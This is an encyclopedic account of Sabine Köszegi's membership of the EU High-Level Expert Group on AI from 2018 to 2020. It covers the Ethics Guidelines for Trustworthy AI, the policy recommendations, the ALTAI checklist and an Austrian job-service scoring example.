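# Sabine Köszegi and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018–2020

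## The expert group and how Köszegi came to join it

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a panel of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society that advised the European Commission, the European Union's executive, from June 2018 to July 2020. It had no power to make law. Its best-known work is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019, a voluntary framework that the Commission later drew on when it prepared binding rules. Sabine Theresia Köszegi, professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, was a member.

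### The strategy and the call for experts

On 25 April 2018 the Commission published its AI strategy, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", after the European Council had asked for a European approach. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the strategy's three pillars: more investment in AI, preparation for the social and economic changes it will bring, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, had coordinated the expert group from inside the Commission, and her account is fairly sympathetic.

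Investment came first among the pillars, and the Commission explained why at the group's first meeting, on 27 June 2018. Khalil Rouhana, the deputy head of the responsible department, told members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in investment. Rouhana gave €20 billion a year as the funding goal for the period after 2020, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). The same speech stressed fundamental rights and fair treatment of citizens, so from the first day the Commission was asking the group both to help Europe compete in AI and to help protect Europeans from it.

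The search for members had begun before the strategy appeared. DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy, opened a public call on 9 March 2018 and closed it a month later. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 seats and three types of application. People could apply in a personal capacity, with a duty to act independently and declare any conflicting interests, or to represent an interest shared by several stakeholders. Organisations such as companies, trade unions and universities could also apply and send a representative. Applicants had to show competence in AI or a relevant field, and the many fields listed included law, philosophy, neuroscience, social science and labour market economics. Members would serve for two years without pay, apart from travel and subsistence expenses.

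The Commission received nearly 500 applications. On 14 June it named 52 members, well above the planned 30. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) does not explain the increase. Smuha points to the criteria, which required DG Connect to seek a balance of gender, age and geographic origin. The 52 members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. The number who came from industry was later disputed.

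### What the Commission asked for, and by when

The group was to write ethics guidelines, recommend policy for the middle and long term, and help the Commission reach a wider public. The Commission stated in a footnote to the call that nothing the group delivered would bind it to any particular follow-up. Some members saw the limits of a voluntary text, and at the first meeting they asked for a legal framework to protect consumers alongside the ethical one. They wanted the mandate to reflect this. The Commission's officials agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protection.

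For the third task the Commission created the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join, and made the expert group its steering group. The role was more modest than its title suggests. In the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), slides for an October 2018 meeting in Helsinki, officials asked members to write blog posts, put questions to the forum while drafting, and urge stakeholders to sign up. About a thousand people had joined by the first meeting. The forum eventually had more than 4,000 members, by the Commission's count.

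The group adopted its texts by consensus where it could and otherwise by simple majority vote. Anyone who voted against or abstained could have their reasons annexed. Smuha argues that this rule kept any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views on the rest. It did deny each set a formal veto, but seeking consensus also gives every objector influence over the wording, which may matter more when 52 people are editing one document.

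The Commission gave the group little time. It wanted a first draft of the guidelines by the end of 2018, six months after the first meeting, and a final version three months later, with the policy recommendations to follow. Smuha reports that members of the group were among the critics of this schedule. Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired the group, with Nozha Boujemaa as vice-chair for the guidelines and Barry O'Sullivan as vice-chair for the recommendations. The members split into subgroups. For fact-finding, the slides from Helsinki listed a "help-line" that named the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture.

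The AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December and received over 500 comments before the consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the draft's page. The group published the final Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019 and its second document, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 26 June.

That same month the Alliance held its first assembly in Brussels, and afterwards the Commission extended the group's mandate by a year. Members had originally signed up for two years, so the extension gave them more work within roughly the term they had expected. Most of it concerned the checklist at the end of the Ethics Guidelines, which the group had not had time to test before publication. By October 2019 the group was planning 50 interviews with organisations that were applying the list, according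 to the European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG*. The mandate ended in July 2020 with a revised checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and a paper that applied the policy recommendations to the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and connected devices.

### Köszegi's work in Vienna

Köszegi came to AI from the study of organisations. She studied business administration in Vienna and Illinois, took a doctorate in social sciences and economics at the University of Vienna, and has held the chair at TU Wien since 2009, according to TU Wien DIGHUM's *Sabine Köszegi*. Trust has been a theme of her research since her dissertation on trust in virtual organisations, which won a University of Vienna prize in 2001. The university's profile page, TU Wien's *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, also lists research on the effect of robots and AI on workplaces and on technology that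 supports people in negotiations and conflicts. Such technology is a type of decision support system, software that helps people reach a decision without making it for them. Köszegi also coordinated a doctoral college at TU Wien called "Trust in Robots" and worked on a Danish social robotics project at the University of Aarhus.

Köszegi began advising on policy in 2017. That August, the Austrian ministry for transport, innovation and technology presented a new advisory body on robots, with Köszegi as chair. The ministry's factsheet also reported that 67% of survey respondents agreed strongly or fairly that Austria needed a comprehensive strategy for dealing with robots (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Innovation und Technologie, 2017). The body held its inaugural session on 24 October 2017 as the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence.

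The Council was similar to, but smaller than, the expert group that the European Commission set up eight months later. By November 2018 the Council's nine members included engineers, a lawyer, a psychologist of robotics, the technical director of an automation company and an official of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. One member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, also sat with Köszegi on the EU expert group.

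That month the Council published its first written statement, the Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz's *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* (2018), a white paper on how Austria should shape its future with robotics and AI. The Council adopted the aims of the Commission's April strategy as aims for Austria "ohne Einschränkung", without reservation, and asked the government for close contact with the expert group and the AI Alliance. Two of its recommendations bear directly on the European work:

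- Austria should develop tools to certify and audit robots and AI systems.
- It should review its ethical and legal framework in close coordination with the Commission, and add rules and standards where the existing ones do not keep people safe.

The Council also wanted AI systems to be transparent and their decisions traceable for the people affected, as far as this was technically possible and helped to protect them. For sensitive uses with high and poorly understood risks, it proposed "sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers, companies and public authorities could learn from a system before it was used more widely. It asked for large retraining programmes for employees.

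Much of this resembles what the expert group was discussing in the same weeks, but it would be a mistake to trace the European texts back to Vienna, because members of the group had already debated seals of approval and third-party audits at a workshop in September 2018, two months before the white paper appeared. Some of them preferred "trustworthy" AI to the draft's "trusted", arguing that developers have to earn trust by showing good results. The point is close to Köszegi's field, but the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) attributes no remark to any member, so it does not show who made it. The white paper is also weaker evidence of Köszegi's own views than something she wrote alone, because it is a collective text that shows what a council under her chairmanship was willing to sign.

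### Köszegi's account of early 2019

On 23 January 2019, in the middle of the consultation on the draft guidelines, *ERCIM News* published a short keynote by Köszegi (2019), *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The magazine is published by a European consortium of research institutes in computer science and mathematics, and the keynote is addressed to computer scientists. In it, Köszegi invites readers to join the AI Alliance and comment on the coming recommendations, which was some of the recruiting the Commission had asked members to do.

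Köszegi writes that she was chosen as an expert in labour science with a research background in decision support systems. That matches the call, in which DG Connect expressly asked for social scientists and people who knew about labour markets.

In her keynote, Köszegi gives the group two aims. Europe has to find its "unique selling proposition" in AI to compete with the United States and China, and it has to deal with the technology's risks to fundamental rights and ethics. She presents these aims as compatible. A good strategy, in her account, gets the most benefit from AI at the least risk, and trustworthy AI is supposed to be how Europe does both. This is the Commission's position, and some of her wording is also close to official language. She writes of a "citizen perspective to build an inclusive society", and nearly the same phrase appears in the minutes of the first meeting. The keynote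 is therefore good evidence that she publicly backed the group's programme in January 2019, but rather poor evidence of where she might have disagreed with it. She also omits the awkward fact that the Commission's officials had noted on their slides the previous October that few members wanted to write for the subgroups on citizens and on the public sector.

Near the end of her account, Köszegi describes the discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional". Drawing on her own discipline, she explains that a problem this complex needs a process that can handle a great deal of information, take in different perspectives and resolve conflicts of interest between stakeholders. In hard moments, she says, she reminded herself of the line in the draft guidelines that describes trustworthy AI as the group's "north star".

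Smuha confirms the difficulty but explains it somewhat differently. Artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, caused the most argument. Members debated whether to list it as a concern until the last hour of the last meeting before they adopted the guidelines. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. Smuha puts more weight on their convictions, while Köszegi puts more on their interests. Both can be right, since the 52 members could disagree for more than one reason, but the difference is relevant to their later disagreement about how industry affected the text.

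### Which part Köszegi worked on

TU Wien's profile credits Köszegi with having "contributed significantly" to three policy papers: the Ethics Guidelines, the Policy and Investment Recommendations and the Austrian white paper. It does not specify what she contributed to each, but the Commission's working papers from autumn 2018 provide some of this detail.

By October the group had divided the guidelines among four subgroups and the recommendations among eight. Two rapporteurs led each subgroup and had to deliver a first draft of its section by 21 October. The European Commission's slides for Helsinki list "Sabine & Thiébaut" as the rapporteurs for "Skills and Education". The slides give only first names, but the attendance record of the first meeting lists all 52 members, including the eight who were absent, and the only matches are Sabine Köszegi and Thiébault Weber. The Commission's agenda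 for 8 November 2018 lists the same pair for the same subject. It is therefore safe to say that Köszegi jointly led the drafting on skills and education for the recommendations in autumn 2018.

The assignment suited a labour scientist. Preparing the workforce was the second pillar of the Commission's strategy. At the first meeting, members had already called for retraining, especially for the people AI would affect most, and for incentives to use AI to improve work rather than replace it.

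Köszegi's part in the Ethics Guidelines is harder to establish. She was not a rapporteur for any of the four subgroups that drafted them. According to the European Commission's slides for 8 November 2018, every member was supposed to join the core writing team of two subgroups, so she may well have written for one of the four. But the slides and the agenda list only the rapporteurs, and her second subgroup is not identified there or in the minutes. The remaining evidence is the university's statement that she contributed and her signature, which all 52 members gave.

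## The Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 and their seven requirements

The text that the 52 members signed has three chapters, each more practical than the last. The group derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights in the first chapter, then turns them into seven requirements for AI systems in the second and suggests ways to meet them. The third chapter is a list of questions that a company or public authority can use to check its own system. The group wrote for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and warned that no such code can replace ethical reasoning about the particular case.

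### Lawful, ethical and robust

The group calls AI trustworthy if it has three properties throughout its life. It must be lawful, complying with all applicable laws. It must be ethical, which can demand more than the law does. And it must be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a well-meant but badly built system can still do harm. None of these properties is enough alone. For example, a face recognition system could be legal and highly accurate but still be wrong to use on a crowd of demonstrators.

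After setting out these three components, the group says little more about the lawful one. It assumes that developers and users obey the law, and states that nothing in the guidelines is legal advice. The treatment is brief partly because the AI HLEG had decided, in its draft of December 2018, to leave any discussion of new or revised regulation to its second document, the policy recommendations. The group had also insisted in that draft that there was no legal vacuum, since Europe already had rules that applied to AI.

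So the omission doesn't show that members thought existing law was sufficient, and some had asked for a legal framework at the first meeting. But it makes the guidelines less useful. Developers learn from them that trustworthy AI must obey the law, but have to find out elsewhere what the law requires of a new kind of system, which is often the harder question.

### From fundamental rights to four principles

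The group begins with rights because the EU's member states have already agreed on them in the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It identifies five families of rights that matter most for AI: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality and solidarity, and the rights of citizens in their dealings with the state. Many of these rights are legally enforceable, and to that extent they belong to the guidelines' lawful component. The group also treats them as moral claims that people have simply because they are human, which lets it draw ethical conclusions that go beyond the law.

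As an example, the AI HLEG derived informed consent from respect for human dignity in its draft. Respect for human dignity means that every person has value, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To make real choices, they need enough information to agree or refuse, so autonomy in practice calls for informed consent.

The final text sets out four principles. The first, respect for human autonomy, means that AI systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and should be designed to add to human abilities. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm, and calls for special care where one side has more power or information than the other, as between employers and employees. Fairness is both substantive, meaning the just distribution of benefits and costs without discrimination, and procedural, meaning the ability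 to contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for, how it works and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision.

Most of this list comes from medicine. As the AI HLEG acknowledged in the draft, the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed autonomy, non-maleficence, justice and beneficence as principles for doctors and researchers. AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then found that these four could accommodate dozens of principles from earlier AI ethics documents, and added explicability as a fifth. It helped that the principles were already familiar and widely accepted. But doctors also have professional bodies, licences and a long tradition of case law that clarify what the principles mean in practice, and AI developers in 2019 had much less of this.

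### What the requirements ask for

Human agency and oversight is the first of the seven requirements. Where a system could harm fundamental rights, its developers should assess that risk before building it, and users should know enough about the system to challenge it. A virtual coach or a recommender system can quietly nudge people towards choices that suit the provider, so the AI HLEG asked in its draft that such systems promote the user's own preferences and idea of wellbeing.

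Technical robustness and safety covers resistance to attack, accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan. In a well-known example included in the draft, small changes to the data cause an image classifier to mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Developers should look for such weaknesses and give the system a fallback, such as switching to fixed rules or waiting for a human operator.

The requirement of privacy and data governance protects the information people provide and what a system infers about them, since records of behaviour can reveal someone's politics or sexual orientation. It also concerns data quality. If pictures of the same person are in both the training data and the test data, the test can make the system look better than it is, so the AI HLEG told developers in the draft to avoid this overlap.

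Under the transparency requirement, developers should keep records of the data and processes behind a system's decisions, make the decisions explainable, and be open about what the system can and cannot do. A customer who writes to a company's chatbot, for instance, should know that it is a chatbot.

Under the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, developers should look for unfair bias, design for people of all ages and abilities, and consult those whom the system affects. An employer that introduces an AI system should inform its workers and involve them throughout. Under the principle of autonomy, the group also hopes that AI will help to create meaningful work. Both passages on work are close to Köszegi's field, but the guidelines do not identify who wrote them.

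The requirement of societal and environmental well-being extends to people who never use the system, future generations and nature. Developers should consider how much energy it takes to train a model and choose the less harmful option. The draft has a footnote about the minerals in batteries, which often come from uncertified mines where people work in inhumane conditions. The requirement also includes caution with systems that could influence elections.

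The last requirement, accountability, calls for audits, protection for people who report problems, and redress for those a system has harmed. Money may be enough redress if a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly rejects it, but the AI HLEG suggested in its draft that a victim of discrimination might need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money.

The group regards all seven as equally important, though a system that recommends songs needs much less scrutiny than one that recommends medical treatment. It proposes technical and organisational methods for meeting the requirements. A developer can build limits into the software, for example, and have a separate process monitor whether the system stays within them. A company can appoint an ethics board, adopt standards or train its staff.

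### Three modes of human oversight

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the official web page for the final text, lists three approaches to oversight. The guidelines define them as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene while developers are designing the system, and can monitor it in operation.
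- Human-in-command means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The claim for medicine shows the difference. Suppose a health insurer uses AI to decide such claims. With a human in the loop, an employee can step in on each claim before the decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system decides claims alone, but staff have helped set its limits and watch the results. If refusals suddenly double, they can investigate and correct the system. With a human in command, the insurer's managers have a broader choice. They might use the system only for small claims, allow employees to overrule it, or withdraw it because seriously ill patients are giving up on claims they should have won.

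These modes can be combined, and an insurer could well need all three. The group notes that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. A bank that screens millions of card payments for fraud, for example, can't have someone look at each of them. The group proposes that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

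*Trustworthy AI. A cooperative approach* (2023), an article on technology regulation, objects that proposals for a human in the loop leave unclear where in the loop the person should be and what exactly they should do. The group's definitions answer the first question fairly well, but not the second. They describe what a person is able to do, but an employee who has thirty seconds for each claim may intervene in almost none of them despite being able to intervene in all. In the draft, the AI HLEG was slightly more specific. It wanted people who use AI at work to be allowed to depart from the system's recommendation, which at least protects an employee who disagrees with it.

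### When principles conflict

The group accepts that its principles can conflict and has no fixed solution for such conflicts. Its main example is predictive policing, in which police use AI to forecast where crimes will happen or who might commit them. This may prevent harm by reducing crime, but it may also involve surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy, which would conflict with the principle of autonomy.

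The guidelines leave open whether police should use such systems. They call for a reasoned, evidence-based decision and for methods of "accountable deliberation" in keeping with democratic participation and due process. A system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. Some rights are exempt from this weighing. In *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a summary for the German think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019) note that human dignity is absolute and may not be balanced against other goods.

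The requirements, like the principles, can conflict. The AI HLEG mentioned in its draft that openness about a system can help people misuse it, and that correcting bias can clash with privacy. For example, a developer may have to collect data on ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic minorities worse.

In such cases the group wants the decision-maker to document the trade-off. A police force would have to record the interests at stake, including those of residents who want protection and of people the system might wrongly mark as suspects. It would then have to assess the risk to each right, justify its choice, and name someone accountable for it. That person would have to keep reviewing the decision, because the forecasts could prove inaccurate or the surveillance could expand. If the force finds no ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in that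 form.

Written reasons for a trade-off are useful because auditors, courts and journalists can test them. But the organisation that wants the system usually also judges whether the trade-off is acceptable. A police force can thoroughly document a bad decision, and the guidelines set up no outside body that could overrule it.

### Explainability and its price

Explainability, which is part of the transparency requirement, is narrower than explicability, one of the four principles. Explainability means being able to explain both the technical process behind a system's output and the human decisions around it, such as why an organisation uses the system.

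According to the guidelines, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever an AI system has a significant impact on their lives. The explanation should be timely and adapted to the recipient, since a layperson and a regulator need different things. How much explanation is needed depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. The group contrasts poor shopping recommendations, which raise few ethical concerns, with a system that assesses whether a prisoner should get parole. The guidelines are voluntary, however, so a prisoner could not rely on them alone to bring a court case.

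The purpose of explanation changed between the draft and the final text. In December the AI HLEG described explicability as a precondition for informed consent. In April it stressed that people cannot properly contest a decision without an explanation of it. The second reason seems stronger. The group had observed in the draft that people consent online without thinking about it. Prisoners and benefit claimants often cannot really refuse, but they still have good reason to want to know why a decision went against them.

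Some AI systems give accurate results that nobody can fully explain. Training a neural network sets a large number of numerical values, and the AI HLEG noted in the draft that these are hard to connect with the results. For such "black boxes", the group accepts substitutes for a full explanation, including audits, clear information about what the system can do, and traceability, meaning records of the data and steps that led to a decision. These records can help to find an error, but they do not always show why the system reached its decision.

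The group also warns that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and that making it more accurate may make it less explainable. A hospital might have to choose between a short set of rules that a doctor can check and a neural network that detects more tumours but provides no explanation. The group does not say which to prefer, so this is another trade-off to document. The trade-off does not always arise, because on some tasks a simple model does as well as an opaque one, and the hospital can then choose the model its doctors understand without losing accuracy.

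In April 2019 Köszegi remarked that the group's work had shown the need for more research on explainability. The AI HLEG had likewise called the explanation of neural networks an open challenge in its draft. The group was therefore asking for explainability that developers could not yet fully deliver. This is defensible for a voluntary framework, which can set a direction for research. In the meantime, however, the guidelines allow the use of a system that decides about parole even if nobody can explain it, provided that substitute measures are in place and the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

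### From the draft to the final text

The December draft had two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and included compliance with the law in the first. The April text makes lawfulness a separate component. The group also cut the five principles to four by dropping beneficence, and renamed non-maleficence "prevention of harm" and justice "fairness". It probably dropped beneficence because a duty to do good is hard to impose. For example, one can require a song recommender not to manipulate its listeners, but it would be odd to call it untrustworthy because it does little for humanity.

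The ten requirements of the draft became seven, mostly through mergers. The table matches them by subject.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
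| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The only new requirement, societal and environmental well-being, covers some of what the group had earlier discussed under beneficence and non-maleficence. The three modes of oversight are also new; the draft called only for different levels of human intervention depending on the system's impact. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes the final framework as more streamlined and more detailed on existing law and on tensions between requirements. The guidance on tensions changed substantially. In December the AI HLEG advised organisations to return to the underlying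 rights, consult an ethics expert and document their trade-offs. By April it had added that some rights allow no balancing and that some systems should not go ahead. The group dropped red lines, meaning outright bans on certain uses, during drafting, and cut its passage on long-term risks to a short call to keep such concerns in mind and assess them regularly.

The sentence that Köszegi had quoted for encouragement in January also changed. The final text described trustworthy AI as the group's "foundational ambition" instead of its "north star". It also stated that people would have confidence in the technology once there was a clear framework for making it trustworthy, whereas the draft had stated that they had to be able to trust it.

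It is difficult to tell how much of this came from the public consultation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) states that the revision followed both the consultation and meetings with representatives of the member states, so the 500 comments were not the only outside influence. The changes most likely to have come from the consultation are those where the group had asked for help. In the draft, the AI HLEG invited readers to suggest further methods for achieving trustworthy AI, and the final text has two new ones, certification and indicators of service quality. Yet even certification might have come from inside the group, since members had discussed seals of approval the previous September. The Commission also reports that stakeholders welcomed how practical the guidelines were, but it had ordered the text and so was not a neutral judge of its reception.

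### Is "trustworthy AI" a confused term?

Some philosophers object to the framework's name, including Thomas Metzinger, who was a member of the expert group. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. On this view, trust is more than reliance. A person relies on a lift to work but trusts a friend to care about keeping a promise. If the friend breaks the promise, the person can feel betrayed, whereas a machine that fails has not betrayed anyone.

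*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) traces the objection to the premise that trust involves a human quality that technologies lack. It warns that continuing to use the term could lead people to hold the wrong agents responsible. For example, a bank's customers may ask whether its algorithm is trustworthy and forget to ask whether the bank is.

The best reply to the charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense is that the group applied the term to people and institutions as well as machines. Its draft already included trust in the laws that govern AI and in the businesses and public bodies that provide it. In the glossary of the final text, the group concedes that trust is not usually a property ascribed to machines, and extends the term to all the people and processes involved in a system's life. It compares AI to aviation, where passengers trust pilots, mechanics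 and safety inspectors as well as the aircraft. The principle of fairness also requires that people can identify who is accountable for a decision. Read this way, the term is not nonsense, but it is still misleading because most people who see "trustworthy AI" on a product will never read the glossary.

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, make a different criticism, more about politics than the meaning of trust. They use the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's concept of an "empty signifier", a term so open that groups with different demands can unite behind it. Companies, ethicists and regulators can all support trustworthy AI because each can interpret it differently. Stamboliev and Christiaens see some value in this, since a shared term helped bring these groups into one framework. But they conclude from a close reading of the guidelines that industry's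 demands dominate ethical ones within that framework.

One can answer that the requirements are less open to interpretation than the term. A company that passes off a chatbot as a human, or offers no redress to people its system has harmed, clearly fails them. This is a good reply to the charge that the guidelines are empty, but a weaker reply to the charge that industry benefits most. Many of the requirements depend on words like "suitable" and "appropriate", and in a voluntary framework the company largely decides what they mean.

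In his lecture slides, *Trustworthiness of AI*, Stamboliev adds that trust should be earned and that some citizens are too vulnerable to refuse AI that discriminates against them. Members of the expert group had made the first point in 2018, when they argued for "trustworthy" over "trusted". The second is harder for the guidelines to address, because people who depend on welfare payments have to deal with the authority's system whether or not it has earned their trust. A right to appeal will help them more than a reason to trust the system.

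## From guidelines to recommendations, a checklist and law

The group addressed its second document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019, to the EU institutions and the member states. In it, the group discussed the question of new law, which it had postponed in December 2018.

### The 33 Recommendations

The AI HLEG's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* arranges its proposals in eight areas. The group expected AI to do good in four of them: society at large, the private sector, the public sector and research. The other four cover what Europe would need for this to happen: data and infrastructure, skills and education, governance and regulation, and funding. The official count is 33 recommendations, but many have several parts. ALLAI, an organisation whose three founders worked on the recommendations, puts the total at over 100 in its summary, also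 titled *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*.

Some of the group's recommendations were symbolic, like the annual AI Awareness Day on Alan Turing's birthday that VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) highlighted. Others would change how institutions handle data. The group wanted children to reach adulthood with a "clean slate", meaning that no company or public body would still hold data about their childhood. Gry Hasselbalch, a member who had pressed for this, gave the reason in the blog post *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations* (2019): most teachers who use "smart" classroom tools have no idea what profiles these create of their pupils, or for whom.

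The digital rights organisation Access Now had a representative in the group but was unhappy with the result. According to its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the document's overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use quickly, at the expense of precautions. In the group's defence, it wanted trustworthy AI to become "the only kind of AI in Europe". But in 2019 there was no binding test for which systems counted as trustworthy, and a government could start spending on AI long before such a test existed.

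In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert Group*, the legal scholar Michael Veale (2020) criticised how the group framed the problems and whose expertise it drew on, and argued that it failed to acknowledge the power that comes with control of digital infrastructure. The group did want competition authorities to consider a company's data advantages, but this kind of market power is only a small part of Veale's concern.

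### Regulation in proportion to risk

The group proposed that lawmakers start by mapping all existing EU rules relevant to AI, evaluating them and looking for gaps. *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (Inside Privacy, 2019) reports that the group wanted lawmakers to consider, for example, whether data protection law was too rigid about researchers' access to public data, and also too weak because its transparency duties do not cover non-personal data.

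Where new rules were necessary, the group wanted lawmakers to sort AI into risk classes and regulate each in proportion to its risk. For especially risky AI, it preferred the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to act before they have full proof of harm. It also asked them to consider making a Trustworthy AI assessment mandatory for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. This went further than the Ethics Guidelines, which left all assessments voluntary.

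Ní Cheallacháin (2019) notes in *An EU Approach to AI* that the group favoured a "principle-based approach" and warned that prescriptive regulation could stifle innovation. A principle-based rule sets a goal, such as effective human oversight, and lets the company choose the method, whereas a prescriptive rule also specifies the method. Principle-based rules stay relevant longer in a fast-moving field, but they are harder to enforce because a company and a regulator can disagree in good faith about whether the company has met the goal.

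### Scoring, surveillance and weapons

Shortly before publication, Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group opposed citizen scoring, mass surveillance and lethal weapons. That is correct, but the group opposed citizen scoring much more firmly than the other two.

ALLAI quotes the group's call to "Ban AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals". Ní Cheallacháin reads this as an implicit criticism of China, which was then testing such a system.

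The group asked governments not to use AI for disproportionate and mass surveillance. It warned that a pervasive system "would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". It also opposed unjustified biometric tracking and identification, such as face recognition, and wanted governments to counter surveillance by companies.

The wording on weapons is the mildest. ALLAI's version is "monitor and restrict the development of automated lethal (cyber) weapons", so the group did not ask for a ban. Of the three, the group set a red line in the strict sense only for scoring. For other cases, it proposed a permanent dialogue with affected stakeholders "to define red lines". This brought back a term the group had dropped from the Ethics Guidelines, though it left others to define most of the red lines.

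### Work, skills and participation

Köszegi and Thiébault Weber had led the first drafting on skills and education. The group published the Recommendations as a collective text, so it would be unsafe to credit Köszegi with any particular measure.

The group's proposals on skills begin in school, where children should practise judgement, creativity and empathy as well as problem solving. Every citizen should also have access to an elementary course on AI. For the workforce, the group wanted governments to map skills shortages and give companies incentives to train their staff. It proposed a European Transition Fund and a stronger European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps people who lose their jobs in large restructurings. According to Ní Cheallacháin, the retraining was also supposed to reduce existing inequality. That would take careful design, because employers tend to offer training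 to staff who are already well qualified.

The group also called for workers to influence the technology itself through representation, consultation and "co-creation", in which people whose jobs a system will change help to design it. It also asked policymakers to address deskilling. A clerk who spends years confirming a system's suggestions can lose the ability to judge a case alone, and so can no longer oversee the system effectively.

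Trade unions welcomed this but wanted more. In a position paper of November 2019, UNI Europa ICTS (2019), a European federation of technology-sector unions, praised the group for recognising workers' information, consultation and participation. But it thought the public debate still paid too little attention to the workforce's practical concerns, and it wanted unions to negotiate over AI. It gave the example that employers have to document how they process data about staff, but unions do not necessarily have a right to see the documents, let alone bargain over the purpose of the processing. Negotiation is important because a collective agreement binds an employer, which could otherwise listen to its staff and then do as it likes.

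### From draft checklist to ALTAI

On the day it published the Recommendations, the group began to test the list of questions at the end of the Ethics Guidelines. Organisations could try the list on their own systems and report back in an online survey until 1 December 2019, and the group interviewed some of them in more depth. More than 300 organisations had signed up by the summer, and over 350 stakeholders eventually took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). This is a respectable number for a voluntary exercise, but a poor measure of how thoroughly they tested the list, since a participant might have answered one survey or spent months on it.

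The group had planned to revise the list by early 2020 but did not present the revised version, ALTAI, until 17 July. The list now had a web version as well as a printed one. ALTAI also moved the fundamental rights impact assessment from an item under human agency to a step to take before all the others.

An organisation works through ALTAI roughly as follows:

1. It brings together people who know different sides of the system. *European Commission's High-Level Expert Group released their final Assessment List for Trustworthy* (2020) mentions developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and front-end staff.
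2. It checks the system against fundamental rights. One question, which Century Associates (2020) reproduces, concerns freedom of expression and assembly, and a follow-up asks for processes to "test, monitor, address, and rectify" infringements.
3. It answers the questions under each of the seven requirements. It can leave out those that do not fit and add others for its sector, as the OECD's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* explains.
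4. It uses the answers to decide what to change.

According to the web version of the AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation can assess a system it develops, buys or already uses. There is no pass mark, and no outsider checks the answers.

### ALTAI and the Austrian job service

The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, is a good case for trying out these questions. In 2018 it announced a statistical system that would sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. It expected those with good prospects to need little help. It planned to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training, on the middle group and to offer people with poor prospects cheaper assistance. The prediction drew on past labour market data and took account of age, education, citizenship, health and gender. Being a woman lowered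 the score, and care duties lowered it further, but only for women. Advisers could move a person to another group.

The exercise that follows is an illustration and is not Köszegi's.

The group asks users of ALTAI what kind of human oversight the system has, whether the people responsible have been trained for it, and what prevents them from relying too much on the system. The AMS could answer the first question easily, because an adviser who can change every classification is a human in the loop. The question about reliance is harder. A busy adviser has little reason to change a classification, particularly if only changes require a written justification. To answer well, the AMS would need to know how often advisers changed classifications and whether they mostly moved people up or down.

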